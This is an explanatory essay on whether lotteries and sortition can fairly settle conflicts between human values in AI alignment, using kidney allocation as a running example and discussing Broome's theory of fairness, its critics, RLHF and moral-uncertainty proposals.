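# Random selection as a way to settle conflicts between human values in AI alignment

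## What it means to settle a value conflict by chance

Random selection means making a choice by a chance device, such as a coin toss or a draw of lots, instead of by judgment, bargaining or a vote. Courts choose jurors this way, and armies have chosen conscripts. Greek and Italian city-states once filled political offices by lot. In *Taming Chance*, the political scientist Jon Elster (1987) gathered dozens of such cases but found few in modern Western societies beyond the jury and the draft.

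AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human values. People's values differ, so whichever values the designers of a widely used system choose, some users will reject them. To settle the conflict, the designers can look for a better argument, follow the majority or defer to an authority. They can also choose at random, openly and with stated odds.

### Fair principles instead of the true morality

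The philosophical starting point for much of this discussion is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), a paper by Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel splits alignment into a technical part (how to get values into a machine) and a normative part (which values to put there). Some researchers hope to skip the normative part by having the machine learn values from human behaviour. Gabriel thinks this doesn't avoid the normative question, because someone still has to choose whose behaviour the machine learns from, and what people do or believe may be wrong.

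Gabriel also doesn't think that designers should try to find the correct moral theory and program it in. Every leading candidate, at least in Western philosophy, either has some strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much open. Even if somebody found the true theory and had good grounds for confidence in it, other people would still reject it. Gabriel draws here on what John Rawls called the "fact of reasonable pluralism", which is that people hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, and evidence and argument won't bring them all to agree. Building a powerful system on one doctrine would therefore impose it on everyone who rejects it. So he asks whether there is a fair way to decide which principles AI should follow when people disagree about morality.

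Gabriel sketches three ways to choose principles. The first looks for principles that people already share for different reasons, with human rights as the main candidate. The second asks what people would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. The third combines people's actual views, either by a formula or through discussion and voting. Voting also appeals to Gabriel because people have then endorsed the principles, which gives them a legitimacy that a written justification can't.

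A lottery is not among the three approaches Gabriel discusses. But Gabriel also says that a good process should confer no arbitrary advantage on any party, and a fair draw arguably meets that condition, since no party is ahead before the draw. Much of the disagreement about lotteries is over whether winning by luck counts as an arbitrary advantage.

Agreement on principles would not end value conflicts either. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely settle how to apply them in a concrete case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how often principles conflict. The study used 21 candidate principles for chatbots and two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of AI answers. A language model judged which answer in each pair each principle favoured. At least two principles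 favoured opposite answers in 15 to 20% of pairs, and in some other pairs no principle favoured either answer. These figures depend on the list of principles and the language model used, so they show little more than that conflict is common in this kind of data.

### The kidney case

Kidney allocation is a convenient example because researchers have already tried to build public values into it. Software helps match donors to patients in the United States, and *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) examines what an AI researcher should do if society wants to prioritise some patients, such as younger ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists the usual principles in medical ethics, which can conflict: do the most good, treat people equally, favour those who are useful to others, and favour the worst off. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*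 (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. The participants gave different weights to the same facts about patients. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six voiced uncertainty about their own judgments.

Suppose a hospital's AI system must recommend which of two patients should get the only available kidney. One is younger, and the other has waited longer. Suppose also that in a survey, 60% of the public favour the younger patient and 40% favour the other.

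This is a **value conflict**, a case in which people's moral values call for incompatible decisions or rules. The patients themselves have **claims**. A claim is a reason, grounded in fairness, why a particular person should receive a good or escape a harm. Not every reason for giving somebody a kidney is a claim. If one patient were a surgeon who would go on to save others, that would be a reason to treat her, but the hospital would not obviously owe her treatment because of it. Patients have **equal claims** when their claims have the same strength and there isn't enough of the good to meet them all.

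The survey respondents disagree about who should get the kidney, but the patients are the ones with claims to it, and most respondents don't need a kidney. The 60–40 split measures opinion. It doesn't by itself show that the younger patient's claim is stronger, or that it is stronger by a ratio of three to two. The patients' claims could be exactly equal despite that split, and even a 50–50 split would be compatible with very unequal claims.

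A **lottery** here means any procedure that decides by chance with known probabilities. A coin toss gives each side the same chance. A **weighted lottery** gives higher chances to stronger claims or to more widely held views. Elster gives two real examples of weighted lotteries. West Germany admitted medical students with a probability proportional to their points on a rating scale, and Georgia's 1832 land lottery gave most citizens one chance but gave war veterans, orphans and some others two.

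The definition requires known probabilities, which excludes choices that are merely arbitrary. Buyl and colleagues found that in one of their datasets, human raters went against the principles in about 29% of the pairs where at least one principle favoured an answer and none conflicted. Those choices may be arbitrary, but they weren't a lottery, because nobody set the odds or agreed to them. Even deliberate draws can go wrong. Elster reports that in the American draft lottery of 1940, no serial number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which is practically impossible with properly mixed numbers.

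People still have to decide to hold a lottery, choose who is in it and set the odds. Elster calls this an intentional choice to use a nonintentional mechanism. Because the choice is intentional, designers who use a lottery are still responsible for that decision.

### Not caring, and not being able to tell

A coin toss can settle hard choices as well as trivial ones. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) separates the two using Elster's distinction between **indifference** and **indeterminacy**. A diner who can't decide between fish and steak is indifferent, because little depends on the result. A doctor with one kidney and two patients faces indeterminacy, meaning that the choice matters greatly but the reasons on each side seem equally strong.

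In standard decision theory, any way of breaking a tie between two options is acceptable, random or not, as *Why Be Random?* (2019) explains. Some theorists also doubt that true ties ever survive further thought. In the doctor's case, though, the choice of tie-breaker seems to matter more. If she picks the patient she finds more likeable, the other patient has grounds for complaint, even though the two options were tied.

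Elster finds several sources of indeterminacy, and they don't all support a lottery equally well. Sometimes the options really are equal, as when two applicants have the same number of points on an agreed scale. Sometimes one option is probably better, but finding out which isn't worth the effort. And sometimes the reasons can't be compared because there is no reliable way to weigh one against another, such as deciding how many years of waiting should offset being ten years younger.

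Equal reasons and incomparable reasons are easy to confuse, since both leave a decision-maker stuck. Slightly strengthening one side's reasons helps to tell them apart. Suppose the doctor learns that the patient who has waited longer has waited a month more than the records showed. If the reasons had been exactly equal, the extra month would settle the choice. If the doctor is still stuck, the reasons were probably never equal. Most value conflicts seem to involve incomparable reasons. But the simplest case for a lottery assumes that both sides have equally good reasons, which is a much stronger claim than that we can't rank them.

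Elster concludes only that we "might as well" use a lottery where reasons run out. Indeterminacy alone does not require one, and the hospital could instead pick the taller patient. He prefers lotteries mainly because they are simple and can be used anywhere, and because most other tie-breakers either invite people to game them or favour people who are already favoured. Many philosophers go further and hold that fairness calls for a lottery between equal claims.

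### How a model learns one side of a conflict

Developers usually train language models on human judgments through preference-based fine-tuning, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Buyl and colleagues describe it, people look at two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B should equal σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

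In the kidney case, if 60% of raters prefer the answer that recommends the younger patient, that answer ends up scoring about 0.41 higher than the other, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6. The reward model therefore retains the split. But the last step favours whichever answer scores higher, so unless the penalty prevents it, the language model ends up recommending the younger patient nearly every time. The 40% who disagree lose in every such case, though nobody has shown that they are mistaken. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that neither this method nor its main rivals can give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree.

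### Three places for chance

The hospital could toss a coin **between the two patients**, giving each a 50% chance of getting the kidney. The public's 60–40 split would not affect the odds, and neither would youth or waiting time once both patients are in the draw. A hospital that thought one patient's claim was somewhat stronger could give that patient a higher chance.

Or it could draw **between the two rules**, "younger first" and "longest wait first", with odds of 60 to 40 to match public opinion, and then apply whichever rule is drawn. In this case the younger patient has a 60% chance, which a weighted draw between the patients could also give. The two procedures give different results if the younger patient has also waited longer. That patient is then certain to get the kidney under either rule, whereas a draw between patients would still give the other patient a chance that neither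 rule supports.

When the hospital draws between rules, how often it draws also matters. If it draws afresh for each kidney, then over 100 cases like this one about 60 kidneys go to the younger patient and 40 to the one who has waited longer. If it draws once and keeps the result, there is a 60% chance that all 100 go to the younger patient and a 40% chance that none do. Every patient's odds before the first draw are the same under both schemes, but the schemes distribute the kidneys very differently.

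AI training already makes some limited use of chance to choose between rules. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model criticises and rates answers using a written list of principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model pulls one principle from the list each time rather than looking at all of them. This hardly counts as settling value conflicts by lot, because the model meets each principle many times and training blends the results into one set of habits, so no identifiable draw decides a particular case. Buyl and colleagues also criticise the method for leaving open how to rank principles when they conflict.

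Finally, chance can be used **to choose the citizens who set the rule**. This is sortition, the selection by lot of people who will deliberate or decide. The health authority draws a panel from the population, and its members hear the evidence, debate it, and write the rule that the AI system will follow. A small panel that mirrors the population in this way is called a mini-public. No patient's treatment then depends directly on a coin toss, and the panel can give reasons for its decision.

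How much luck remains depends on the size of the panel. If its members voted as they would have in the survey, a panel of 25 would have a majority for the younger patient about 85% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A panel of one would favour the younger patient 60% of the time, the same odds as the draw between rules. Deliberation may change people's minds, which is the usual reason for holding it. The list from which members are drawn also matters. In a New Jersey case that Elster describes, the list for drawing jurors had about 180,000 names for some 130,000 people of the right age, so many of them had two chances of selection, and the defence successfully challenged the process.

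### Three senses of "acceptable"

Whether any of these procedures is acceptable depends on what "acceptable" means. A lottery may be acceptable in the sense of **morally permissible**, meaning it wrongs nobody. Philosophers argue about this from cases and principles. Surveys cannot settle it because, as Gabriel notes, people can be mistaken.

A lottery may also be acceptable in the sense that people **approve of it when asked**. Surveys and experiments are the right evidence for this, but their results conflict. Keren and Teigen cite a large Swiss survey in which only 26% of respondents rated a lottery as an acceptable way to choose a site for nuclear waste. In their own experiments, most people refused a coin toss in matters of life and death. But in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), most participants preferred to flip a coin over who should get a kidney when they had that option.

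In a third sense, which probably matters most to a public institution, a conflict is settled when **those who lose accept the result as legitimate**. A loser can dislike the outcome and still accept that the hospital had the right to decide that way. Elster's evidence on how losers respond is mixed. In seventeenth-century England, drawing lots sometimes let a candidate for Parliament stand aside without dishonour, because losing by chance hurt less than being rejected by his neighbours. But some candidates refused the draw, and in a study of the American draft lottery, the men who lost tended to think less of themselves afterwards.

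Approval in a survey is weak evidence of this kind of acceptance, because most respondents have nothing at stake. Who loses also depends on what is chosen at random. When the hospital tosses a coin between patients, the loser is a sick person who may die without the kidney. When it draws between rules, the losers include everyone who believes in the rule that wasn't drawn and must now live with a hospital that follows the other one.

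## Philosophical arguments about lotteries between people with equal claims

If a hospital tosses a coin to decide which of two patients with equal claims gets a kidney, one of them still goes without. Philosophers who defend the coin toss think the hospital owes that patient something too, and that an equal chance is the closest it can come to providing it. John Broome developed the most influential version of this argument in *Selecting People Randomly* (1984) and *Fairness* (1990).

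### Broome's theory of fairness

Broome's theory starts from claims, which he distinguishes from utility and rights. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, use the theory to argue for lotteries in automated decisions, and they explain the differences with two patients who need the same kidney. A hospital that considers only utility performs the transplant that would produce the greater total benefit, and has no further reason to consider the other patient. If one patient had a right to the kidney, that patient should get it whatever the other needed. Claims are weaker than rights because a stronger claim can defeat them. But a patient whose claim is defeated still had a claim, and a hospital that simply overrides it treats her unfairly.

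Claims can rest on need, merit or desert. Some exist only when there is something to distribute, so even the best candidate has no claim to a job at a company without vacancies. Claims are also comparative, so what fairness requires for one person depends on everyone else's claims. Broome argues that a fair distribution satisfies claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to a sum of money should each get half, and if one person's claim is twice as strong as the other's, that person should get twice as much.

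The principle can't be fully followed when two patients have equal claims to one kidney, because half a kidney is no use to either. The hospital will satisfy one claim fully and leave the other entirely unmet. Some unfairness is therefore inevitable, but Broome thinks a lottery reduces it by giving each patient an equal chance of getting the kidney. He calls this chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim, meaning a partial substitute for the good itself.

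Broome treats fairness as one consideration among several, so he doesn't conclude that hospitals must always hold a lottery. The case for a draw depends on how much fairness matters and how close the claims are. He thinks fairness matters a lot when lives are at stake. He also admitted in 1984 that the reasons favouring two candidates never exactly balance in practice. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, uses this admission to argue against lotteries, because a theory that covered only exact ties would apply to almost no real cases.

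Broome extends the argument for lotteries to unequal claims. If two patients with equal claims should have equal chances, it would be odd for one of them to have no chance if her claim were very slightly weaker. So he proposes a weighted lottery, which gives weaker claims some chance.

### Calculating the odds

Jain and colleagues put this into a formula. Each person *i* has a score *c*_i between 0 and 1 for the strength of their claim, and the probability of winning a single draw is

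*p*_i = *c*_i / (*c*_1 + *c*_2 + … + *c*_n)

Suppose three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and a lottery gives each person a chance equal to their claim divided by the total. The total is 2.0, so their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. An algorithm that always picks the person with the strongest claim gives them chances of 100%, 0% and 0%. If there are two units of the good, the first winner leaves and the other two enter a second draw under the same rule. If the person with the claim of 0.9 wins first, the other two have chances of about 55% and 45% in the second draw.

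Jain and colleagues derive two conditions from Broome: stronger claims should get higher chances, and no claim should get a chance of zero. Ranking fails both, because it gives some people no chance and treats claims of 0.6 and 0.5 alike. A draw with equal odds fails the first, because stronger claims get no higher chance. The formula satisfies both conditions, but so do many others that give different chances. Odds in proportion to the squares of the claims, for example, would give 57%, 25% and 18%. The formula also works only if somebody can measure claims well enough to say that 0.9 is one and a half times as strong as 0.6.

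The weighted lottery can also save fewer lives than ranking. If the three scores are each patient's probability of surviving with the kidney, the chosen patient survives 90% of the time under ranking but only 71% of the time under the weighted lottery (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5). The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that when claims are very unequal, the result can be grossly unfair as well as wasteful. Jain and colleagues adapt his objection to a patient with a 99% chance of survival and another with a 1% chance. The second patient would occasionally win, and it's hard to see how anyone could convince the first patient that this was fair.

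One proposed solution is a partial lottery. An employer with 100 interviews to offer could give 50 to the top 50 applicants and draw the other 50 from the next 100, with odds that depend on the strength of their claims. Applicants with very strong claims are then certain to get an interview, and those with very weak claims have no chance. In simulations, a partial lottery of this kind reduced the expected benefit by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

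The case for randomness becomes stronger when several institutions make decisions about the same people. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring software. Suppose the three people in the example apply to five employers, each with one interview to give. If every employer holds its own weighted draw, the person with the claim of 0.5 has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of losing all five. If all five employers use the same ranking, she loses every time, and so does the person with the claim of 0.6. In one set of simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered expected benefit by about 2% but reduced by more than 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

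This gain depends on independent draws. Five employers that all followed one draw would exclude the losers as thoroughly as a shared ranking does. Five employers with different but sensible rankings might also exclude fewer people, without any lottery. So repeated exclusion is a good reason for everyone not to use the same system, but it only partly supports Broome's view that each decision should give each claimant a chance.

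### Whether a chance can satisfy a claim

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning questions whether anyone has shown that lotteries are obligatory. He doesn't object to holding one, but he challenges the view that a rescuer who can save only one of two people, with equal claims and no other differences, does wrong by simply picking one. He examines three defences of that view, based on surrogate satisfaction, fair procedure and consent.

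Henning argues against surrogate satisfaction by imagining several hungry people and a single can of food. If the person in charge gives out can openers before deciding who gets the can, everyone has a reason to want an opener. But giving the can and one opener to the winner would make just as much sense, and the losers gain nothing from having openers. Henning thinks that a chance is likewise worth having if there is going to be a lottery, but that this doesn't make a lottery better for anyone than other ways of deciding.

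He also describes a rescuer who will either toss a fair coin between two people or save whichever of them is named on a piece of paper. Each thinks the name is equally likely to be theirs or the other person's. Their prospects of survival are 50% either way, so Henning sees no reason for either to give up anything for the coin toss. If the chance were a further good, the coin toss would be worth more than the paper, and a person should sometimes accept a slightly lower prospect of survival to get it, which seems absurd. The chance matters to people because they may survive as a result, so treating it as a separate benefit counts the same good twice. A past chance also seems to be worth little to someone who has lost, since a person who lost a fair toss would be glad of a new draw even at worse odds.

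Economists had a similar debate decades earlier. If saving either person is worth *u*, a coin toss is worth ½*u* + ½*u* = *u*, the same as saving the first person outright. On John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism, the two options are therefore equally good. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives the second person "a fair shake". Henning, who isn't a utilitarian, thinks Harsanyi may have been right.

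Broome's defenders can reply that fairness concerns how people's prospects compare. Dividing chances equally needn't create more welfare, just as dividing money equally doesn't create more money. Fumagalli reports a version of this reply in which a lottery gives each person an equal amount of something they have equal reason to value. The reply answers the charge of double counting, but Broome's defenders then need another explanation of why a claim to a kidney is also a reason to get a chance of one. As far as the two people know, the name on the paper also gives them equal prospects, so equal prospects alone can't show that the rescuer must toss a coin.

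### Impartiality without a coin

Other defenders of lotteries care less about what people receive than about how the decision is made. Once a coin is tossed, nobody's prejudice can affect the result. Henning agrees, but points out that other methods also keep prejudice out. A rescuer could draw a random date and save the person whose birthday comes next. If one person's birthday falls a week before the other's, the first will win about 98% of the time, without any bias against the second. If impartiality is all that matters, the chances don't have to be equal, and the rescuer could also save whoever blinks first or just pick someone.

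Just picking someone seems riskier than tossing a coin, because people may have biases they don't notice. Henning replies that the same biases would already have affected the judgment that the claims are equal. A sexist official is unlikely to rate a man and a woman as equally deserving and then show bias only when picking between them. He argues that if we trust officials to recognise a tie, we should trust them to pick. But an official who picks has two opportunities to be biased, and a coin toss removes one of them. This seems a good reason to use a coin, though perhaps not enough to make picking wrong.

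Henning accepts that public institutions may also have a duty to show that they are impartial, but he thinks quotas do this better. Suppose a hospital repeatedly has to choose between a man and a woman with equal claims. Over ten cases, a fair coin would favour the same sex at least seven times about 34% of the time. If the hospital instead tosses once to decide which sex goes first and then alternates, every patient has a 50% chance and each sex is chosen five times. He sees little reason to keep even the initial toss.

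His example assumes that patients differ only in sex, but real patients also differ in accent, wealth and likeability. A quota balances only the traits its designers thought to include, while a new draw each time stops officials from acting on any of these traits. A draw is also harder to manipulate than a quota, under which a patient who knows whose turn is next could time her registration to match.

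The remaining defence relies on consent. If two people want the same car and agree to toss a coin for it, the loser breaks an agreement by taking it anyway. Henning points out that the toss binds the loser only because both agreed to it. A rescuer usually can't ask two castaways for their consent, and saying that they ought to agree because a lottery is fair assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. A hospital, by contrast, can publish its procedure and ask the public to approve it before anyone knows who will need a kidney. That would be real consent, although a patient with failing kidneys can hardly refuse to join the waiting list.

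### What to tell the loser

Another justification for lotteries is that the hospital can tell the patient who loses that the odds were fair and that she could easily have won. On this account, a good lottery must have equal odds and also let the loser see herself as a possible winner.

Suppose a hospital chooses between two middle-aged patients by comparing the random numbers that once determined which university each attended. Those numbers were as random as a coin toss, but with a different number the losing patient would have gone to another university, met other people and perhaps become quite a different person. Telling her "You could have won" is therefore not very convincing. If the hospital tosses a coin today, she could have won without anything else in her life having been different.

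The birthday rule fails because a hospital that used it couldn't tell the loser that the odds were fair. Henning concedes that losers would find "we had no particular reason" less consoling than "you had an equal chance". But even if one procedure is easier to justify to losers, the others don't necessarily wrong them. Telling losers about their odds also justifies the result to them only if the odds matched their claims. A patient with a much stronger claim wouldn't be satisfied to hear that she could easily have won a coin toss.

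### How close the claims must be

Fumagalli argues that even if lotteries are sometimes fair, hospitals should rarely use them to allocate scarce treatments. He considers arguments for lotteries based on convenience, ties, equal chances, fairness, incomparable claims and the danger of discrimination. In his view, each supports a lottery in fewer cases than its proponents think, and hospitals should usually give the treatment to the patient with the strongest claim.

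The disagreement is clearest when claims are almost equal. Suppose the strengths of two patients' claims would justify chances of 51% and 49%. Giving the treatment to the first patient reduces the other's chance from 49% to zero, which Broome's supporters consider far too large a loss for such a small difference in claims. If the chances were 99% and 1%, the patient with the weaker claim would lose only one percentage point, and a lottery hardly seems worthwhile. Fumagalli objects that Broome's supporters are assuming fairness is about chances. On other theories, it is fair to treat the patient with the stronger claim if the hospital can reliably tell who that is. He adds that nobody has said how small the difference must be before a lottery becomes fairer.

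The lack of an exact boundary isn't a serious problem, because cases can fall clearly on either side of a vague one. Broome's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks a slightly weaker claim still has some weight after the claims are compared, whereas his critics think the comparison settles the matter. Neither side has an argument that the other has to accept.

Fumagalli also points out that weighted lotteries require more information than rankings, because a hospital has to know how much stronger one patient's claim is, not just whose claim is stronger. This is especially difficult when the reasons are incomparable. If nobody can say how many years of waiting offset being ten years younger, the hospital can't set odds in proportion to the claims. It could still give each patient a 50% chance, but that wouldn't mean it had found their claims to be equal.

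The best reply is that hospitals and other institutions often can't tell reliably whose claim is stronger. Jain and colleagues tested this with Swiss unemployment records from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year without help. About 44% of the people in the data stayed unemployed that long, compared with about 63% of the quarter whom the models ranked highest, so the rankings were useful but often wrong. When the researchers gave half the places to the people at the top and filled the rest by lottery from people near the cutoff, the success rate fell by only 0.8%. The rankings therefore contained little information about which people near the cutoff needed help.

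In another test, they trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. People whom every version ranked in the top quarter got a place, and people whom only some versions ranked there entered a weighted draw. For one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lot and lowered the success rate by 0.2%. These results show that a higher score is not always good evidence of a stronger claim. Because they come from job assistance, they don't show how often doctors can distinguish between patients.

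Jain and colleagues exclude some decisions from randomisation, such as criminal trials, because a court should decide whether each defendant is guilty rather than compare defendants' claims to an acquittal. With a partial lottery, they also let clear differences between claims decide the outcome. Much of their disagreement with Fumagalli is therefore about how often differences are clear.

### Groups of different sizes

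Even when people have equal claims, there may be more of them on one side. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek considered a choice between saving one group of strangers and saving a larger one. He said he would toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance of being saved. Many philosophers took him to mean that a coin toss is obligatory. Henning thinks this is a misreading, because Taurek also thought it permissible to save one friend instead of five strangers.

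Jens Timmermann suggested a weighted lottery in 2004. If one person is on one island and two are on another, the rescuer spins a wheel with an equal sector for each of the three. If the wheel lands on either of the two who are together, the rescuer saves both. The person alone has a one-third chance of survival, and the other two each have a two-thirds chance.

Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, tries to refute both proposals with a story about Batman. The Joker will randomly divide three hostages into a pair and a single person. Batman must choose which group to save, and the Joker will kill the other. Before the division, each hostage has a two-thirds chance of survival if Batman chooses the pair, one-half if he tosses a coin, and five-ninths if he spins Timmermann's wheel. Even someone who wants the highest equal chance for everyone should therefore choose the pair.

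The Joker then puts Alice and Bob together and Carol alone, but he loses the form, so Batman has to fill it out again at one o'clock. Now a coin toss is the only way to give Carol the same chance as the others, so the principle that required Batman to save the pair at noon requires him to toss a coin. Bradley finds this absurd because Batman has learned nothing that should change his mind, and at noon Carol herself would have wanted him to save the pair. Bradley concludes that rescuers should always save the greater number.

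A defender of equal chances could say that the Joker's random division has already given everyone a fair chance, so Batman doesn't need to hold another draw. Bradley answers that the same would then be true of people whom unpredictable winds had blown onto different islands, and nobody would call that a lottery. But the cases differ because Batman knowingly let the division determine who would live at noon, whereas nobody used the wind to decide anything. Henning tentatively suggests that a chance event counts as a lottery only if someone intends the decision to depend on it. If so, Batman can keep his original choice, and a rescuer facing two islands may still have to toss a coin. The drawback is that what Batman should do at one o'clock then depends on what he intended at noon.

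The Batman story doesn't affect the simplest kidney case, in which both patients would benefit equally and nothing else is at stake. But Bradley extends it to cases where one life is at stake on each side and one side also offers a small extra benefit, such as a cure for a third person's sore throat. Everyone would choose the side with the extra benefit before knowing their own position, and he thinks the rescuer should stick to that choice afterwards. If he is right, even a tiny advantage breaks a tie, and weighted lotteries between nearly equal patients are rarely justified.

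In *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, Adams (2020) objects to weighting by group size for a different reason. He understands the worry that automatically saving the largest group ignores the people in smaller ones, but he argues that a lottery weighted by size, in its most plausible form, also fails to show equal moral respect for each person. Timmermann could reply that everyone gets an equal sector of the wheel, and that people in the larger group have better odds only because a rescuer who goes to save one of them can save the others on the same trip. Whether this is equal respect depends on whether people should have equal sectors or equal chances of survival. The objection doesn't obviously apply to a draw between individuals whose odds depend on the strength of their own claims.

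### Conditions for a tie-breaking lottery

Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, defend a more limited use of lotteries. They discuss drugs for rare diseases, which are often expensive and have little evidence behind them because there are so few patients to study. They leave surrogate satisfaction aside, partly because it is hard to explain how a chance can stand in for a drug. Their case for a lottery has three conditions:

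1. There isn't enough of the good for everyone who could benefit, and dividing it further would make it useless.
2. The relevant reasons, such as need, expected benefit and cost-effectiveness, don't settle who should get it.
3. The decision-maker has a duty to choose impartially.

If only the first two hold, a lottery is permissible, but so is picking. The duty of impartiality makes a lottery, or possibly some similar procedure, obligatory. Bond and colleagues think that public health systems have this duty because they have committed themselves to fair procedures. Henning disagrees with them because he thinks institutions can show their impartiality without a lottery.

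Bond and colleagues don't expect many exact ties between drugs. Most of these lotteries would therefore settle cases where the evidence is too limited to rank the drugs or the reasons are incomparable. In those cases, the odds are equal because there is no reason to set them any other way.

In one example, 20 patients qualify for a drug, but the clinic can afford to treat only 15. Ten have clear priority, and nothing relevant separates the other ten. The clinic treats the ten with priority and draws lots among the others for the remaining five places, giving each a 50% chance. A lottery avoids a problem with the usual alternative, first come, first served, which favors patients who have money, transport or a quick diagnosis because they tend to reach the front of a queue sooner.

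One advantage of a queue is that it takes waiting time into account. As long as funding continues, every patient eventually reaches the front, though for some that may be too late. Bond and colleagues think that patients who lose a lottery should be able to enter the next draw, but these patients could lose again. If the chance of winning stayed at 50%, one patient in eight would still be without the drug after three draws.

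Before any draw, officials should also check for relevant differences they have overlooked. Huesch (2012), in *One and done?*, warns that using a random device doesn't make people's claims equal. He thinks that when two patients have the same medical need, a kidney should go to the one who hasn't already had a transplant. The ethical guidelines he discusses reject this and ignore past transplants.

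Bond and colleagues discuss what losers could challenge on appeal. A drug company could argue that officials hadn't followed the procedure, or that there was no tie to break because the evidence favoured its drug. To make the second argument, it would need to know which other drug was in the draw and how officials had compared the two, but health systems often keep this information confidential.

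## Whether the case for lotteries carries over from people to values

Patients who enter a lottery for a kidney all need the kidney, but a moral view has no needs, so a hospital that rejects the rule "longest wait first" doesn't harm the rule. If the hospital owes anyone a fair chance when it chooses a rule, it must be the people who hold the view or would benefit from it. So an argument for choosing between two patients by coin toss may not support choosing between two rules that way.

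### Two proposals for drawing lots between values

Kathleen Creel, a co-author of Jain's paper on lotteries in automated decisions, extends Broome's theory to alignment in a talk called *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*. She starts from Gabriel's idea that alignment is largely a matter of finding a fair procedure for choosing principles. People with a stake in an AI system have conflicting values, and their claims differ in strength. A patient with failing kidneys presumably has a stronger claim than a healthy taxpayer to influence the allocation rule. Creel applies Broome's principle of proportion to these claims and concludes that AI systems need some randomness in their decisions. She finds this view especially compelling for AI because one system can operate at great scale, many institutions may use the same system, and institutions share data.

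The other proposal comes from the study of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. One answer is to follow the theory one is most confident in. Another is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each theory's rating of an option by one's confidence in the theory and choosing the option with the highest total. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests picking a theory at random instead, with odds that match one's confidence in each.

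In the post's example, someone is 1% confident in Kantian ethics, 30.42% in average utilitarianism (maximise average well-being) and 68.58% in total utilitarianism (maximise the sum of well-being). She lays the percentages end to end and draws a number between 0 and 100. Average utilitarianism covers 1 to 31.42, so she acts on that theory if she draws 31. She draws again whenever her confidence changes, or at fixed intervals such as once a day.

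The draw is quick, and a theory with 50% of her confidence can't shut out one with 49%. It also doesn't require her to put different theories' ratings on a common scale, and it avoids a problem with how theories are counted. If she divided total utilitarianism into three equally likely versions, each would have 22.86%, and average utilitarianism would become her favourite theory although she had learned nothing. In a draw, the three versions together would still have a 68.58% chance of being selected.

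Commenters on the post objected that a draw ignores how much is at stake. One imagined a person split evenly between average and total utilitarianism. She can take an action worth +5 on the average view and −100 on the total view, or do nothing, which is worth 0 on both. With a draw, she takes the action half the time. But the action's expected choiceworthiness is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−100) = −47.5, so doing nothing is better, at least if the two theories' numbers are comparable. A defender of the draw replied that if stakes count, an unlikely theory with enormous stakes can outweigh all the others.

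Another commenter described two envelopes, one with $10 and the other with fake money. A player who is 55% confident that one of them holds the $10 pays $1 for an envelope and then gets 100 chances to pay another $1 to switch. If she draws again each time, she'll switch about half the time and spend about $50 to win at most $10. In the moral version, each switch is an act that both theories count as slightly wrong. The defender answered that the stakes may differ between choices, and that inconsistency may be worth accepting to avoid fanaticism. But the defender thereby concedes that a series of draws can lead to an outcome that every theory condemns. The post's author wasn't convinced by the model either, and thought some version of expected choiceworthiness would work better.

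### Who has the claim

The forum post calls the draw fair because every theory gets a chance. But nobody is wronged when a theory loses inside one person's head, so the case for the post's proposal has to rest on its practical advantages. Creel's argument avoids this problem because the claims belong to stakeholders, but it needs an account of what they have a claim to.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares moral disagreement with two simpler kinds. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact, and an AI system that knows the cinema is closed needn't send them there out of respect for Alice. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to discover, and the system should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because people may be wrong, as Alice is, but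 also seem entitled to a fair compromise. Robinson thinks designers should consider the moral risks of both approaches when deciding whether to treat moral opinions as evidence or seek a compromise.

Suppose the hospital treats the 60–40 split in the kidney survey as evidence, so that "younger first" has a 60% chance of being the right rule. Always following that rule gives the hospital a 60% chance of being right, while drawing between the two rules at 60–40 odds lowers that chance to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If both mistakes are equally bad, the draw only makes the hospital wrong more often. Matching the odds to opinion makes sense only as a compromise between people.

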